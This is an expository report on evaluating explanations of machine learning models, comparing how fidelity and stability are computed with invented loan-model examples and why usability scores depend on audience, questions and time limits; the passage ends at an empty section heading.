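# Why the usability of model explanations is harder to measure than their fidelity and stability

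## What fidelity, stability and usability mean

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced an output, or how the model behaves in general. Many current models are too complicated for anyone to read directly, and some of them help decide who gets credit, which diagnosis a doctor considers or which job applicant gets an interview. Researchers have built many methods for generating explanations, but they have had more trouble agreeing on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

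A hypothetical bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The model turns six facts about each applicant (income, open loans, payments missed in the past year, years in the current job, age and postcode) into a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. One applicant scores 0.38. Her refusal letter includes a short note explaining that two missed payments counted most against her, three open loans also counted against her, and her income counted slightly in her favour.

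The note is an explanation, meaning anything that conveys to a person why a model gave an output or how it behaves. A list of rules, a heatmap laid over an image or a paragraph of written reasons would also qualify. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines the word almost as broadly and doesn't require an explanation to be correct or intelligible. This breadth is useful because it lets us measure an explanation's quality separately. The note is also a local explanation, because it concerns a single decision. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses a rejected loan application to illustrate local explanations, and contrasts them with global explanations, which describe a model's general patterns.

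The bank's note is based on a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. If the average applicant scores 0.60, the attribution might assign −0.20 to the missed payments, −0.12 to the open loans, +0.08 to income, +0.02 to years in the job and nothing to age or postcode, which brings this applicant's score to 0.38. Not every attribution method produces numbers that add up this way. The note puts the three largest numbers into words.

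**Fidelity** is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's output. The bank can test its note by setting the missed payments to zero, leaving everything else alone and running the model again. If the score hardly changes, the note is wrong, however sensible it sounds. If the model relied on postcode, a note naming postcode would have high fidelity, even though a regulator might object to that reason. An applicant who reads such a note can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem with judging explanations by eye.

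"Matches" can mean two things here. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) asks how far the predictions of a simple stand-in model agree with those of the original. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) ask whether the explanation captures the model's true decision-making process. If the bank's model bases its refusals on missed payments, a rule such as "refuse anyone with three or more open loans" would misstate its reasons but could still reproduce nearly all of its decisions, because people with many loans also tend to miss payments.

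**Stability** is how little an explanation changes when someone alters the input slightly or runs the method again. If a second applicant earns €10 a month less than the first and is otherwise identical, the model may refuse him too but give him a note that puts years in the job at the top. This instability matters in practice because, as Subhash and colleagues observe, people tend to assume that an explanation for one case also applies to cases that look similar. Some methods also rely on random sampling, so repeated runs may produce different notes for the same application.

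**Usability** is how far an explanation lets a given audience answer given questions correctly within a given time. The applicant might have ten minutes to answer three questions: would the model approve her if she paid off one loan, if she had missed no payments, or if her income rose by 5%? The bank can get the correct answers by running the model on each altered application. The fixed collection of questions is the question set, and the people who answer it are the panel. Some of them would guess that missed payments matter even without an explanation, so the study also needs a no-explanation baseline, which is how well comparable people answer the same questions when told only that the application was refused.

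Usability in this sense concerns what people get right. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly distinguish actual understanding from perceived understanding, which a questionnaire records. If an applicant feels well informed but answers all three questions wrong, the explanation was not usable for that applicant.

### How the properties come apart

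Suppose the bank sends the applicant the model itself, as a file of several thousand numbers. This explanation has perfect fidelity, but in ten minutes she would probably do no better than someone who has only the letter.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on a similar case. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell him, and held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". It suggested that the firm could tell him how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which would answer nearly the same kind of question as those in the applicant's question set.

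Suppose the letter reads "Your income was too low". This is short and clear but false, because her income raised her score. She finds a better-paid job, applies again and is refused again. For explanations that people act on, Subhash and colleagues stress that there should be no false positives, meaning that changing any listed feature should change the output. The sentence would also do badly on usability, because the correct answers come from the model and the sentence would lead people to wrong ones. An explanation therefore has to be more than easy to read to be usable.

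It is less clear how much fidelity a usable explanation needs. Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible past some minimum, but they acknowledge that other researchers accept rougher approximations for particular users and tasks. The loan example gives those researchers some support, because the original note loses a little fidelity by leaving out years in the job, yet the applicant does no worse on her three questions.

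An explanation can be perfectly stable and convey nothing. The bank could send every refused applicant the sentence "Your application did not meet our lending criteria", which would stay the same whatever the input but tell them nothing. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out more generally, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, that optimising for low sensitivity alone produces a trivial constant explanation.

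A faithful explanation may have to be unstable. If a model penalises a third open loan heavily but a second hardly at all, two applicants who are nearly identical except that one has two loans and the other has three should get different explanations. Pinto and Paquette treat stability as a prerequisite for faithfulness, but that seems right only where the model's output changes gradually with its inputs. Subhash and colleagues tie an explanation's robustness partly to the curvature of the model's function.

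### What each property relates to what

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches the model. Stability is how similar the explanations are for neighbouring cases, or across repeated runs, with the model held fixed. A computer can calculate both, using the formulas in the next section, without anyone reading the explanation. Usability is how well an explanation helps a particular person do a task in the time available. The score can change if the reader is a loan officer instead of a loan applicant, or has one minute instead of ten, even when the model and the explanation stay the same, so no explanation has a single usability value.

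Measuring fidelity and stability can also require human judgement. Stumpf and colleagues list the model as the source of fidelity and the human as the source of actual understanding, but they list both for stability, since somebody may have to decide which inputs count as similar, such as whether two applicants who differ only in postcode do. They add that fidelity may need a ground truth that people have verified. Researchers can make these judgements once, when they set up the measure, whereas measuring usability requires new participants for each new explanation, and usually for each new audience.

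### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations by how much of the real situation they keep. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do real tasks. For the bank, loan officers could review actual refusals with and without the notes, while researchers count how many of the model's errors they catch. The task can also be a shortened version of the job, provided that domain experts still do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by people help others do the same task.

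Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a proxy task, a simplified version of the work the explanation is meant to support. For example, crowd workers might see invented applications and have thirty seconds for each. A proxy task costs less, can draw on a larger pool of participants, and lets researchers control one factor at a time, such as severe time pressure.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It measures a formally defined proxy for quality, such as the number of features in the note or a computed fidelity score. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure in question. They also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

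A researcher's claim should match the level of the evidence. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) say that researchers commonly break this rule by drawing human-centred conclusions from purely technical metrics. They propose that anyone who introduces a new metric declare its level on a standard form. In the loan example, a bank would break the rule if it computed a high fidelity score and then announced that its customers understand their refusals.

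### Predicting what the model will do

Two tests are common at the human-grounded level. One is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a given input. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong. For example, if the bank's model would approve an applicant who is certain to default, the correct prediction is "approve".

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of the test, participants see an explanation and an input together, so the explanation can give away the answer without conveying how the model works. This problem is called answer leakage. For example, a note about what "counted most against" an applicant more or less reveals a refusal. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoid it by explaining one group of cases and testing people on another.

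"Counterfactual simulation" refers to two different tests, both of which start from a case whose output the person already knows. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask what must change in the input to produce a different output. Pinto and Paquette ask the same question but offer the possible changes as multiple-choice options. Hase and Bansal instead give people the changed input and ask them to predict the output, which they argue scales better than collecting creative answers. The later literature on language models, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), defines the test as Hase and Bansal do, and this report uses the term that way from here on.

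For the loan, the older form is "Name one change that would get this application approved" and the newer form is "She pays off one loan. Does the model approve?" The newer question is easier to mark, but someone who guesses will be right about half the time if the answers are balanced. A feature attribution is not enough to answer it. An applicant who sees −0.20 beside her missed payments may add the 0.20 back, get 0.58 and expect approval. Whether the model would give 0.58 depends on how it combines the six facts, and Subhash and colleagues note that a list of attributions does not by itself give a way to predict an output.

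Simulatability is how well people, or stand-ins for them, can predict a model's outputs. It is usability for questions about what the model will do. The applicant may have other questions, such as whether she has grounds for a complaint, and simulatability doesn't measure usability for those.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a way to measure usefulness. It also repeats an earlier view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a human or a language model acting as a judge. (A language model or other program that answers in a person's place is called a simulated participant.) Both readings are defensible, because success requires an explanation that is right about the model and a reader who can follow it. A low score alone does not show which was missing.

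### Competing names

None of these terms is standard. Timo Speith, in a talk included by Stumpf and colleagues, found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications. Subhash and colleagues warn that different papers use "robustness", "stability" or even "fidelity" for the same property. Researchers also disagree about the word "explanation". Dembinsky and colleagues reserve it for the process that generates an output, and call the output an explanans. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, argue that the word means little until someone specifies the role, the audience and what the system can convey about its own reasoning.

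In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) set out an early list of three similar requirements for explanations: explicitness, faithfulness and stability. The most confusing conflict in terminology is over "consistency". *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) uses it to mean that similar cases get similar explanations, and uses "stability" to mean that repeated runs agree. Dembinsky and colleagues call agreement between repeated runs "consistency".

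| Source | Match with the model | Similar inputs | Same input again | Nearest term to usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | faithfulness | stability | – | explicitness |
| Sokol and Flach | soundness, completeness | consistency | stability | usability (wider sense) |
| Phillips and colleagues | explanation accuracy | – | – | meaningful |
| Subhash and colleagues | fidelity, faithfulness | robustness, sensitivity | – | downstream evaluation metric |
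| Pinto and Paquette | faithfulness | stability | – | intelligibility |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | fidelity | continuity | consistency | comprehensibility |
| Stumpf and colleagues | fidelity | stability | – | actual understanding |
| Stefanowski | fidelity | stability | identity | usefulness |

The last column holds approximations. Intelligibility and comprehensibility, for instance, do not build in a fixed set of questions or a clock.

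Unlike the rest, Sokol and Flach list soundness and completeness, their two measures of fidelity, among the usability requirements, because truthfulness is one of the things that matter to the person receiving an explanation. The example of the applicant with the pointless pay rise shows that it does matter. But making fidelity part of usability by definition rules out asking whether people answer more questions correctly when an explanation has a high fidelity score, which is a question for experiments.

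## How fidelity and stability are computed without people

To compute fidelity or stability, a researcher alters some inputs, runs the model on them and does arithmetic on the results. Most of the calculations here use the hypothetical bank's loan model as an example, and all its numbers are invented.

### Agreement with a simple stand-in

Some explanations are themselves small models. The bank might summarise its loan model as "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments" and compare the rule's decisions with the model's on 100 applications. If they agree on 92, the rule has a fidelity of 92 ÷ 100 = 0.92. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) calls this external fidelity, because it compares decisions and ignores how the model reaches them. The score also has to be compared with a benchmark. If the model refuses 90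 of the 100 applicants, a rule that refuses everybody scores 0.90, so 0.92 is only a small improvement.

When the model outputs a score instead of a decision, researchers often measure fidelity with R². They divide the stand-in's squared error by the squared error of always guessing the model's average output, then subtract the result from 1. R² is 1 for a perfect stand-in, 0 for one that does only as well as guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse.

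In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) test feature attributions by using them to predict the model's scores. They average the attributions that a feature receives at each of its values, which gives one curve per feature, and add up the curves to predict the model's score for new cases. They tried this on 13 real datasets with several attribution methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a prediction's distance from a baseline among the features, and its curves reproduced the models with an R² of 0.80. LIME fits a small linear model to altered copies of one case, and its curves reached 0.54, or 0.76 after rescaling. Shuffling the values within each SHAP curve lowered its R² to −0.42, so the result depends on what the explanation contains. Selbæk and Hammer compare the test to asking people to predict a model, but acknowledge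 that it measures only how much a fixed formula can extract from the explanations.

### Deletion and insertion

Most other fidelity tests change the input. In a deletion test, the researcher uses the explanation to rank the features from most in favour of the decision to most against it. She then replaces them one at a time with a neutral value, such as the average applicant's, and records the model's support for the decision after each step. The refused applicant has an approval score of 0.38, so support for refusal starts at 0.62. If the explanation ranks the features correctly, support should fall quickly.

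| Features replaced | Support for refusal, missed payments first | Support for refusal, income first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Area under the curve | 0.358 | 0.475 |

The middle column follows the bank's original note, and the right-hand column follows the false letter blaming the applicant's income. The area is the average height of the line through the seven points, and a smaller area is better.

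An insertion test instead starts from the average applicant, whose support for refusal is 0.40, and restores the real values in the same order, so a higher area is better. The areas are 0.662 for the original note and 0.545 for the false letter. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, which would be about 0.30 for the note and 0.07 for the letter.

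Other tests suit explanations that pick out a few features without ranking them. Comprehensiveness is how much support drops when the researcher removes the chosen features, and sufficiency is how much it drops when she keeps only those features. If the explanation picks missed payments and open loans, comprehensiveness is 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32 (higher is better) and sufficiency is 0.62 − 0.72 = −0.10 (lower is better).

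Deletion uses only the order of the features. Infidelity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues, also tests the size of each attribution:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x, I is a random alteration, and φ is the list of attributions, read as amounts per unit of each feature. The product φ · I is the drop in output that the attributions imply, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. If the attributions imply a drop of 0.06 and the output falls by 0.10, the squared error is 0.0016. Infidelity is the average of these errors over many alterations. Faithfulness correlation, a less strict measure, replaces random groups of features and tests only whether the implied and actual changes rise and fall together.

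### Altering the features an explanation leaves out

If an explanation has picked out the important features, small changes to the others shouldn't matter much. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, use this idea to define a prediction gap. They hold the explanation's top few features fixed, add a little random noise to all the others, and average the absolute change in the model's output:

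prediction gap = average of |f(x) − f(x̃)|, where x̃ is the noisy copy of x

Suppose the bank holds missed payments and open loans fixed, adds noise to the other four facts five times, and gets scores of 0.39, 0.37, 0.38, 0.40 and 0.36. These differ from 0.38 by an average of 0.012, which is a small gap. If the note had named age and postcode instead, the bank would have added noise to missed payments as well, and the gap might have been 0.09. The amount of noise also matters, because almost any explanation gets a small gap when there is very little noise.

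### Overlap with a known answer

For a few models, researchers can see directly which features matter most. A logistic regression has one weight per feature, so Dai and colleagues take the features with the largest weights and calculate what share of them also rank highest in the explanation. If the model's three most important features are missed payments, open loans and postcode, and the explanation lists missed payments, open loans and income, the overlap is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

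A deep neural network has no such list of weights, so researchers often plant a known signal in synthetic data. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. The researchers measured how far each heatmap overlapped the lesion, but they call this plausibility and keep it separate from fidelity. A model might ignore the lesion and rely on patient details in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlighted the background would then describe the model correctly but score badly on overlap. A planted signal tests fidelity only if the model has learned to use it.

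### Change in explanation divided by change in input

Stability requires two explanations and a distance between them. A common definition is

stability ratio = ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖

where x and x′ are similar inputs, e(x) and e(x′) are their explanations, and the double bars stand for distance. Suppose the bank rescales every fact to run from 0 to 1 and finds a second applicant who differs from the first only by 0.1 on income. His score is 0.37, almost the same as hers. But his attribution for missed payments is −0.08 where hers was −0.20, and his attribution for years in the job is −0.11 where hers was +0.02. Those changes of 0.12 and 0.13 add up to 0.25, so the ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.1 = 2.5. His note would begin with open loans and hers begins with missed payments, although the model treats them nearly alike.

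Researchers usually try several neighbours and keep the largest ratio. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a fixed distance of the input, with no division, while Dai and colleagues take the average change. These searches tend to use few neighbours. *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes an attribution method, uses ten random samples for each of its stability measures, which can easily miss the worst neighbour. The ratio also depends on how the researcher scales the inputs, and researchers have no agreed value at which an explanation is stable enough.

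Repeated runs on the same input need a different formula. Velmurugan and colleagues generated ten explanations for each case and checked how often each feature made the list of most important ones:

stability by subset = 1 − (average variance of a feature's presence) ÷ [(k/d)(1 − k/d)]

Here d is the number of features and k is how many appear on each list. If the bank's method lists two of the six facts in each of ten runs, with missed payments on every list and open loans and income each on half of them, the score is about 0.58, compared with 1 for identical lists. In their own tests, SHAP was much more stable than LIME.

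### How often the model has to run

Suppose the bank tests 1,000 applications and alters each one 50 times. It needs 51,000 model runs: 50,000 for the altered inputs and 1,000 for the originals. A small model that takes a thousandth of a second per run would finish in under a minute. A large one that takes two seconds per run would need about 28 hours on a single machine, though the bank could spread the work over several.

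Stability takes more computing to measure than fidelity, because every altered input needs a new explanation. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that read documents, allowed 200 samples for each LIME explanation. At that rate, explaining the bank's 51,000 inputs would take 10.2 million model runs. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reports fidelity for 1,000 images but stability for only 100 of them, because of the computing involved.

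Even so, the bank can repeat the test as often as it likes. It can keep the same applications and random seed, switch to another attribution method or list three features instead of two, and rerun the whole test that afternoon. Since everything else stayed the same, any difference in the score comes from the change in design. By contrast, people who have already answered questions about a model can't come to those questions fresh. The bank can also compare groups of applicants with no extra effort. Dai and colleagues made such comparisons for six explanation methods on three datasets and found that gaps in explanation quality between groups were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear.

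Free software makes this even easier. Quantus offers several dozen metrics, OpenXAI includes versions of the prediction gap, and Saifullah and colleagues released the torchxai library alongside their benchmark. Lago and colleagues recommend first computing consistency, plausibility and fidelity on existing data, then asking doctors to test only the explanations that pass. This is a sensible way to save doctors' time if the computed scores reliably filter out bad explanations.

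None of these scores change if the bank rewrites its note in plainer language but keeps the same attributions.

### What replaces a deleted feature

A computer can't simply delete a feature from most models. It has to replace the feature with something else, and the choice of replacement can determine the result.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a standard image classifier, comparing more than 15 attribution methods using 11 kinds of replacement, including black pixels, average colours, random noise and blurred or shuffled patches. The deletion test ranked the methods differently depending on the replacement, so someone who wanted a particular method to win could look for a replacement that favoured it.

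They also proved that the problem arises in a linear model, whose workings nobody disputes. Suppose a model outputs 3a + b, and an input has a = 0.1 and b = 1 (invented numbers again). Replacing a with zero changes the output by 0.3, and replacing b with zero changes it by 1, so b looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a instead changes the output by 1.5 on average, and adding it to b changes the output by 0.5, so a looks more important, though both rankings are correct for the alteration used.

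Replacement can also create inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. If the bank gives a 20-year-old applicant the average applicant's 12 years in the job, the model must score a person who can't exist, and the result may reveal little about how it scores real applicants. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings hardly changed with the choice of replacement. This is not very reassuring, because insertion starts from an almost blank image, and 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the image reasonably natural, so they designed a new one that improves the trade-off.

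### Metrics that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with two missed payments or three open loans, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the missed payments gets a perfect score for sufficiency, because they are enough for a refusal, but zero for comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse her without them.

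Shanklin and colleagues mainly examine a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The method compares the applicant with a reference profile that would win approval, divides the gap between their scores among several factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit raise her risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. The method splits the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either her credit history or her credit use would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, she would have no reason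 to check it after reading the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because the metrics test different claims that an explanation might imply, not because one metric is right and the others are faulty. Someone therefore has to decide which claim matters for the purpose. I think this is right about many of the conflicts, but it makes a single "fidelity" number hard to interpret unless the researcher also defends the choice of test.

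The disagreement can be large in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail faithfulness metrics to written explanations for a set of commonsense questions. The metrics conflicted on 48% of cases on average across four language models, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% to 54% across the models.

Other comparisons are more encouraging. Saifullah and colleagues ran 13 explanation methods through 17 metrics, on eight datasets and four models, and found moderate to strong agreement among several of the fidelity metrics. They judged infidelity unsuitable because it gave almost every method nearly the same score. They also rejected monotonicity, which is either 0 or 1, because a little noise was enough to fail it and it was usually 0. Agreement between metrics is only modestly reassuring, though, since many of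 them share the same basic operation. Occlusion scored as the most faithful method overall, but it works by covering parts of the input and observing the output, which is roughly how several of the metrics work too. The benchmark also used the same replacement values for both.

### Perfect scores for explanations that ignore the model

If the bank sent every applicant the same sentence, its stability ratio would be 0 ÷ 0.1 = 0, the best possible. The fault would be obvious in a repeated sentence, but a heatmap can have a similar fault and still look convincing. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that heatmaps often resemble the output of a simple edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model.

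Researchers can test an explanation's fidelity by replacing the model's learned weights with random ones and generating the explanation again. If it looks the same as before, it can't have reflected what the model learned. Passing this test proves much less, since an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong about it.

Stability can also conflict with fidelity when features carry nearly the same information. Suppose the bank records missed payments over one year and over two years, and the two figures almost always match. Each time the bank retrains its model, the new version may switch from relying on one figure to relying on the other. A ranking that follows each version will keep changing, and keeping the ranking constant means fixing the order without looking at the model, which will be wrong about half the time. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under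 these conditions no complete ranking of the features can be both faithful and stable. This result concerns stability across retrained models, not across similar applicants, but a bank that updates its model every few months would face the conflict.

### Testing the metrics on explanations of known quality

Fidelity metrics exist because nobody knows the true explanation for most models, which also makes it hard to tell whether a metric works. Researchers have tried to get around this by either starting from explanations they know to be right or deliberately damaging explanations to see whether the metrics detect the damage.

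Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, chose the first. They trained decision trees on 50,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree checks one pixel after another, so they could list exactly which pixels led to each output. They took 1 to be a perfect score on three metrics, but these explanations scored 0.79, 0.78 and 0.22. With textured backgrounds instead of black ones, the scores were 0.30, 0.49 and 0.23.

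They concluded that the metrics are too unreliable for real use, but some of the shortfall may have other causes. The 0.22 comes from a metric that measures the average fall in the model's output, which needn't reach 1 even for a perfect explanation. The list of pixels was certainly right, but each pixel's weight came from how the tree was built and may differ from the pixel's effect on a particular output. The fall from 0.79 to 0.30 is harder to attribute to such causes, because the explanations came from the tree itself in both experiments.

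Selbæk and Hammer took explanations for models trained on the 13 real datasets and made worse copies, either by adding noise to the curves or by shuffling each curve's values. A metric passes if it scores the original above the damaged copy, which random guessing would do half the time. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) had named this kind of success rate "diagnosticity".

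| Metric | Original beats copy with mild noise | Original beats shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| R² of the rebuilt model | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Sparseness | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Sparseness and complexity measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features, not its fidelity, but benchmarks often report them alongside fidelity scores as signs of quality. Max-sensitivity measures stability and doesn't check the explanation against the model either. It probably did well because noise and shuffling both make a curve jagged, and a smooth curve that was wrong throughout might have passed. The result for infidelity is the most worrying, because this metric is supposed to measure fidelity but usually gave a shuffled explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer suggest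 that shuffling leaves the sizes of the attributions intact, and that infidelity mostly tests size.

Haufe and colleagues raise a different objection, which would apply even to a metric that passed. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure, blood pressure also rises with age, and age has no connection with the disease. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Deleting age makes the model worse, so an attribution that marks age as important does well on deletion tests. A doctor who sees that attribution may wrongly conclude that older patients are more at risk. If fidelity means matching the model, the attribution is correct, because the model does use age. Comparing the explanation with the model would therefore not reveal the doctor's mistake, which is about the disease.

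These scores still have practical advantages, because a bank can compute them at little expense and get the same answer whenever it repeats a test with the same settings. But the infidelity measure would also give better scores to the same scrambled explanations on every rerun. Repeating a calculation shows that its result isn't an accident of sampling. Checking whether it measures fidelity requires explanations whose quality somebody has established in another way.

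## Why one explanation can have many usability scores

A fidelity score depends on settings that a researcher can write into a program. A usability score also depends on the audience, the questions and the time limit, as a formula makes explicit:

usability = A(explanation, audience, questions, time) − A(nothing, audience, questions, time)

Here A is the share of questions that people answer correctly. The second term is the baseline without an explanation, so the result is a gain in percentage points. A misleading explanation can make it negative. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use the same subtraction but leave out time. They compare how often an observer predicts a model's output when given both the input and the explanation with how often the observer predicts it when given only the input.

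### A ranking that reverses

The hypothetical bank writes two general explanations of its loan model. One is a short rule, "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments". The other is a long rule that covers all six facts about an applicant, with exceptions. The bank shows people new applications and asks whether the model would approve each one. A different group takes each version of the test. All the figures are invented.

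| Time per question | Short rule | Long rule | No explanation | Gain, short rule | Gain, long rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 80% | 60% | 55% | 25 points | 5 points |
| 120 seconds | 82% | 95% | 60% | 22 points | 35 points |

In 30 seconds, people can apply the short rule but can't finish the long one. In 120 seconds, they can finish the long rule, which is right about applicants that the short rule gets wrong. The usability ranking reverses even though the rules and their fidelity stay the same. If both gains changed at a steady rate between those two times, they would be equal at about 85 seconds.

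The short rule's gain falls from 25 to 22 points even though people do slightly better with it, because the people with no explanation improve by more. Whether this counts as a decline depends on how the gain is calculated. With a baseline of 55%, an explanation can add at most 45 points, and the short rule adds 56% of that. At 120 seconds, it adds 55% of the 40 points available. A researcher who reported gains as a share of the points available would find that the time limit hardly affects the short rule's gain, though the ranking would still reverse.

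### The audience, the questions and the baseline

Changing the audience can affect a usability score as much as changing the time limit. Loan officers who have worked with the model for years might get 90% right with no explanation, so an explanation could add at most 10 points. In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024), experts understood a text explanation better than a graph, while non-experts understood both about equally well. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, found that the effects of explanations differed greatly between predicting whether defendants would reoffend and predicting what kind of forest covers an area. They link the difference to how much people know about each subject, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

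The choice of questions can more than halve a usability score, even with the same people and the same explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed people a feature attribution chart for someone applying for a higher credit limit. The chart could answer some questions, such as which two factors mattered most, and people got 67.6% of these right. It couldn't answer others, such as whether the model's score would rise if one of the features increased. For these, people chose the correct response, "cannot tell from this explanation", only 28.7% of the time. Both figures are plain accuracies, not gains over people without a chart.

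Without a control group that gets no explanation, a study can make a useless explanation look good. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) compared text and graphical explanations of group recommendations with such a control group, and found no significant difference in how well people understood the system. Without the control group, the researchers could have reported only how many questions people answered correctly, and the explanations would have received some of the credit.

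In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) varied the learner while keeping the explanations the same. Experts had labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that supported each label. A language model then learned to predict the labels, with or without the highlights. When it had the highlights, it either directed its attention to the highlighted words or learned to reproduce the highlights as a second task.

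| Reviews studied | Accuracy without highlights | Gain when highlights direct attention | Gain when the model learns to reproduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 6.0 points | −0.3 points |
| 900 | 79.0% | 4.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |

So the effect of the same kind of highlights ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 6 points. More reviews made one gain smaller and the other larger. The learner was a program, and people might show different patterns, but they also vary in how they use an explanation and how many examples they have seen.

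### A property known only by its effects

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) argues that usability scores vary because nobody can manipulate or measure interpretability directly. Designers can change the number of features, the screen layout, or whether people see the model's workings, and researchers can measure how well people predict the model's output or whether they notice its mistakes. Interpretability is a latent property that these design choices influence and that in turn affects the measurements. Researchers can only infer it from its effects, much as psychologists infer intelligence from answers to test questions. User behavior, rather than the designers' intuition, should therefore determine what counts as interpretable.

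If this is right, a designer can't show that an explanation is usable by showing that it is short. Each outcome also needs its own measurement, because one change may affect outcomes differently. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, seeing a simple model's workings helped people predict its output, but visible workings made people worse at correcting a serious mistake.

That result makes it doubtful that the scores reflect a single latent property. Psychologists treat intelligence as one variable partly because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. If the same change in presentation improves one outcome and worsens another, it seems better to treat the outcomes as measures of separate abilities and report a score for each.

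Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reach a similar position in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, drawing on research into how people explain things to each other. On this view, an explanation fills a gap between what someone understands and what they need to understand for their purpose, so its quality depends on that gap. An engineer debugging a model may insist on fidelity, while a layperson using it to make a decision may give up some fidelity for brevity.

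Fidelity also seems to be a latent property, since researchers infer it from deletion tests and other measures that can disagree. But the conditions of a deletion test are all in its code and data, while those of a usability test include the participants' existing beliefs, which the researcher may not know.

### What a valid question set needs

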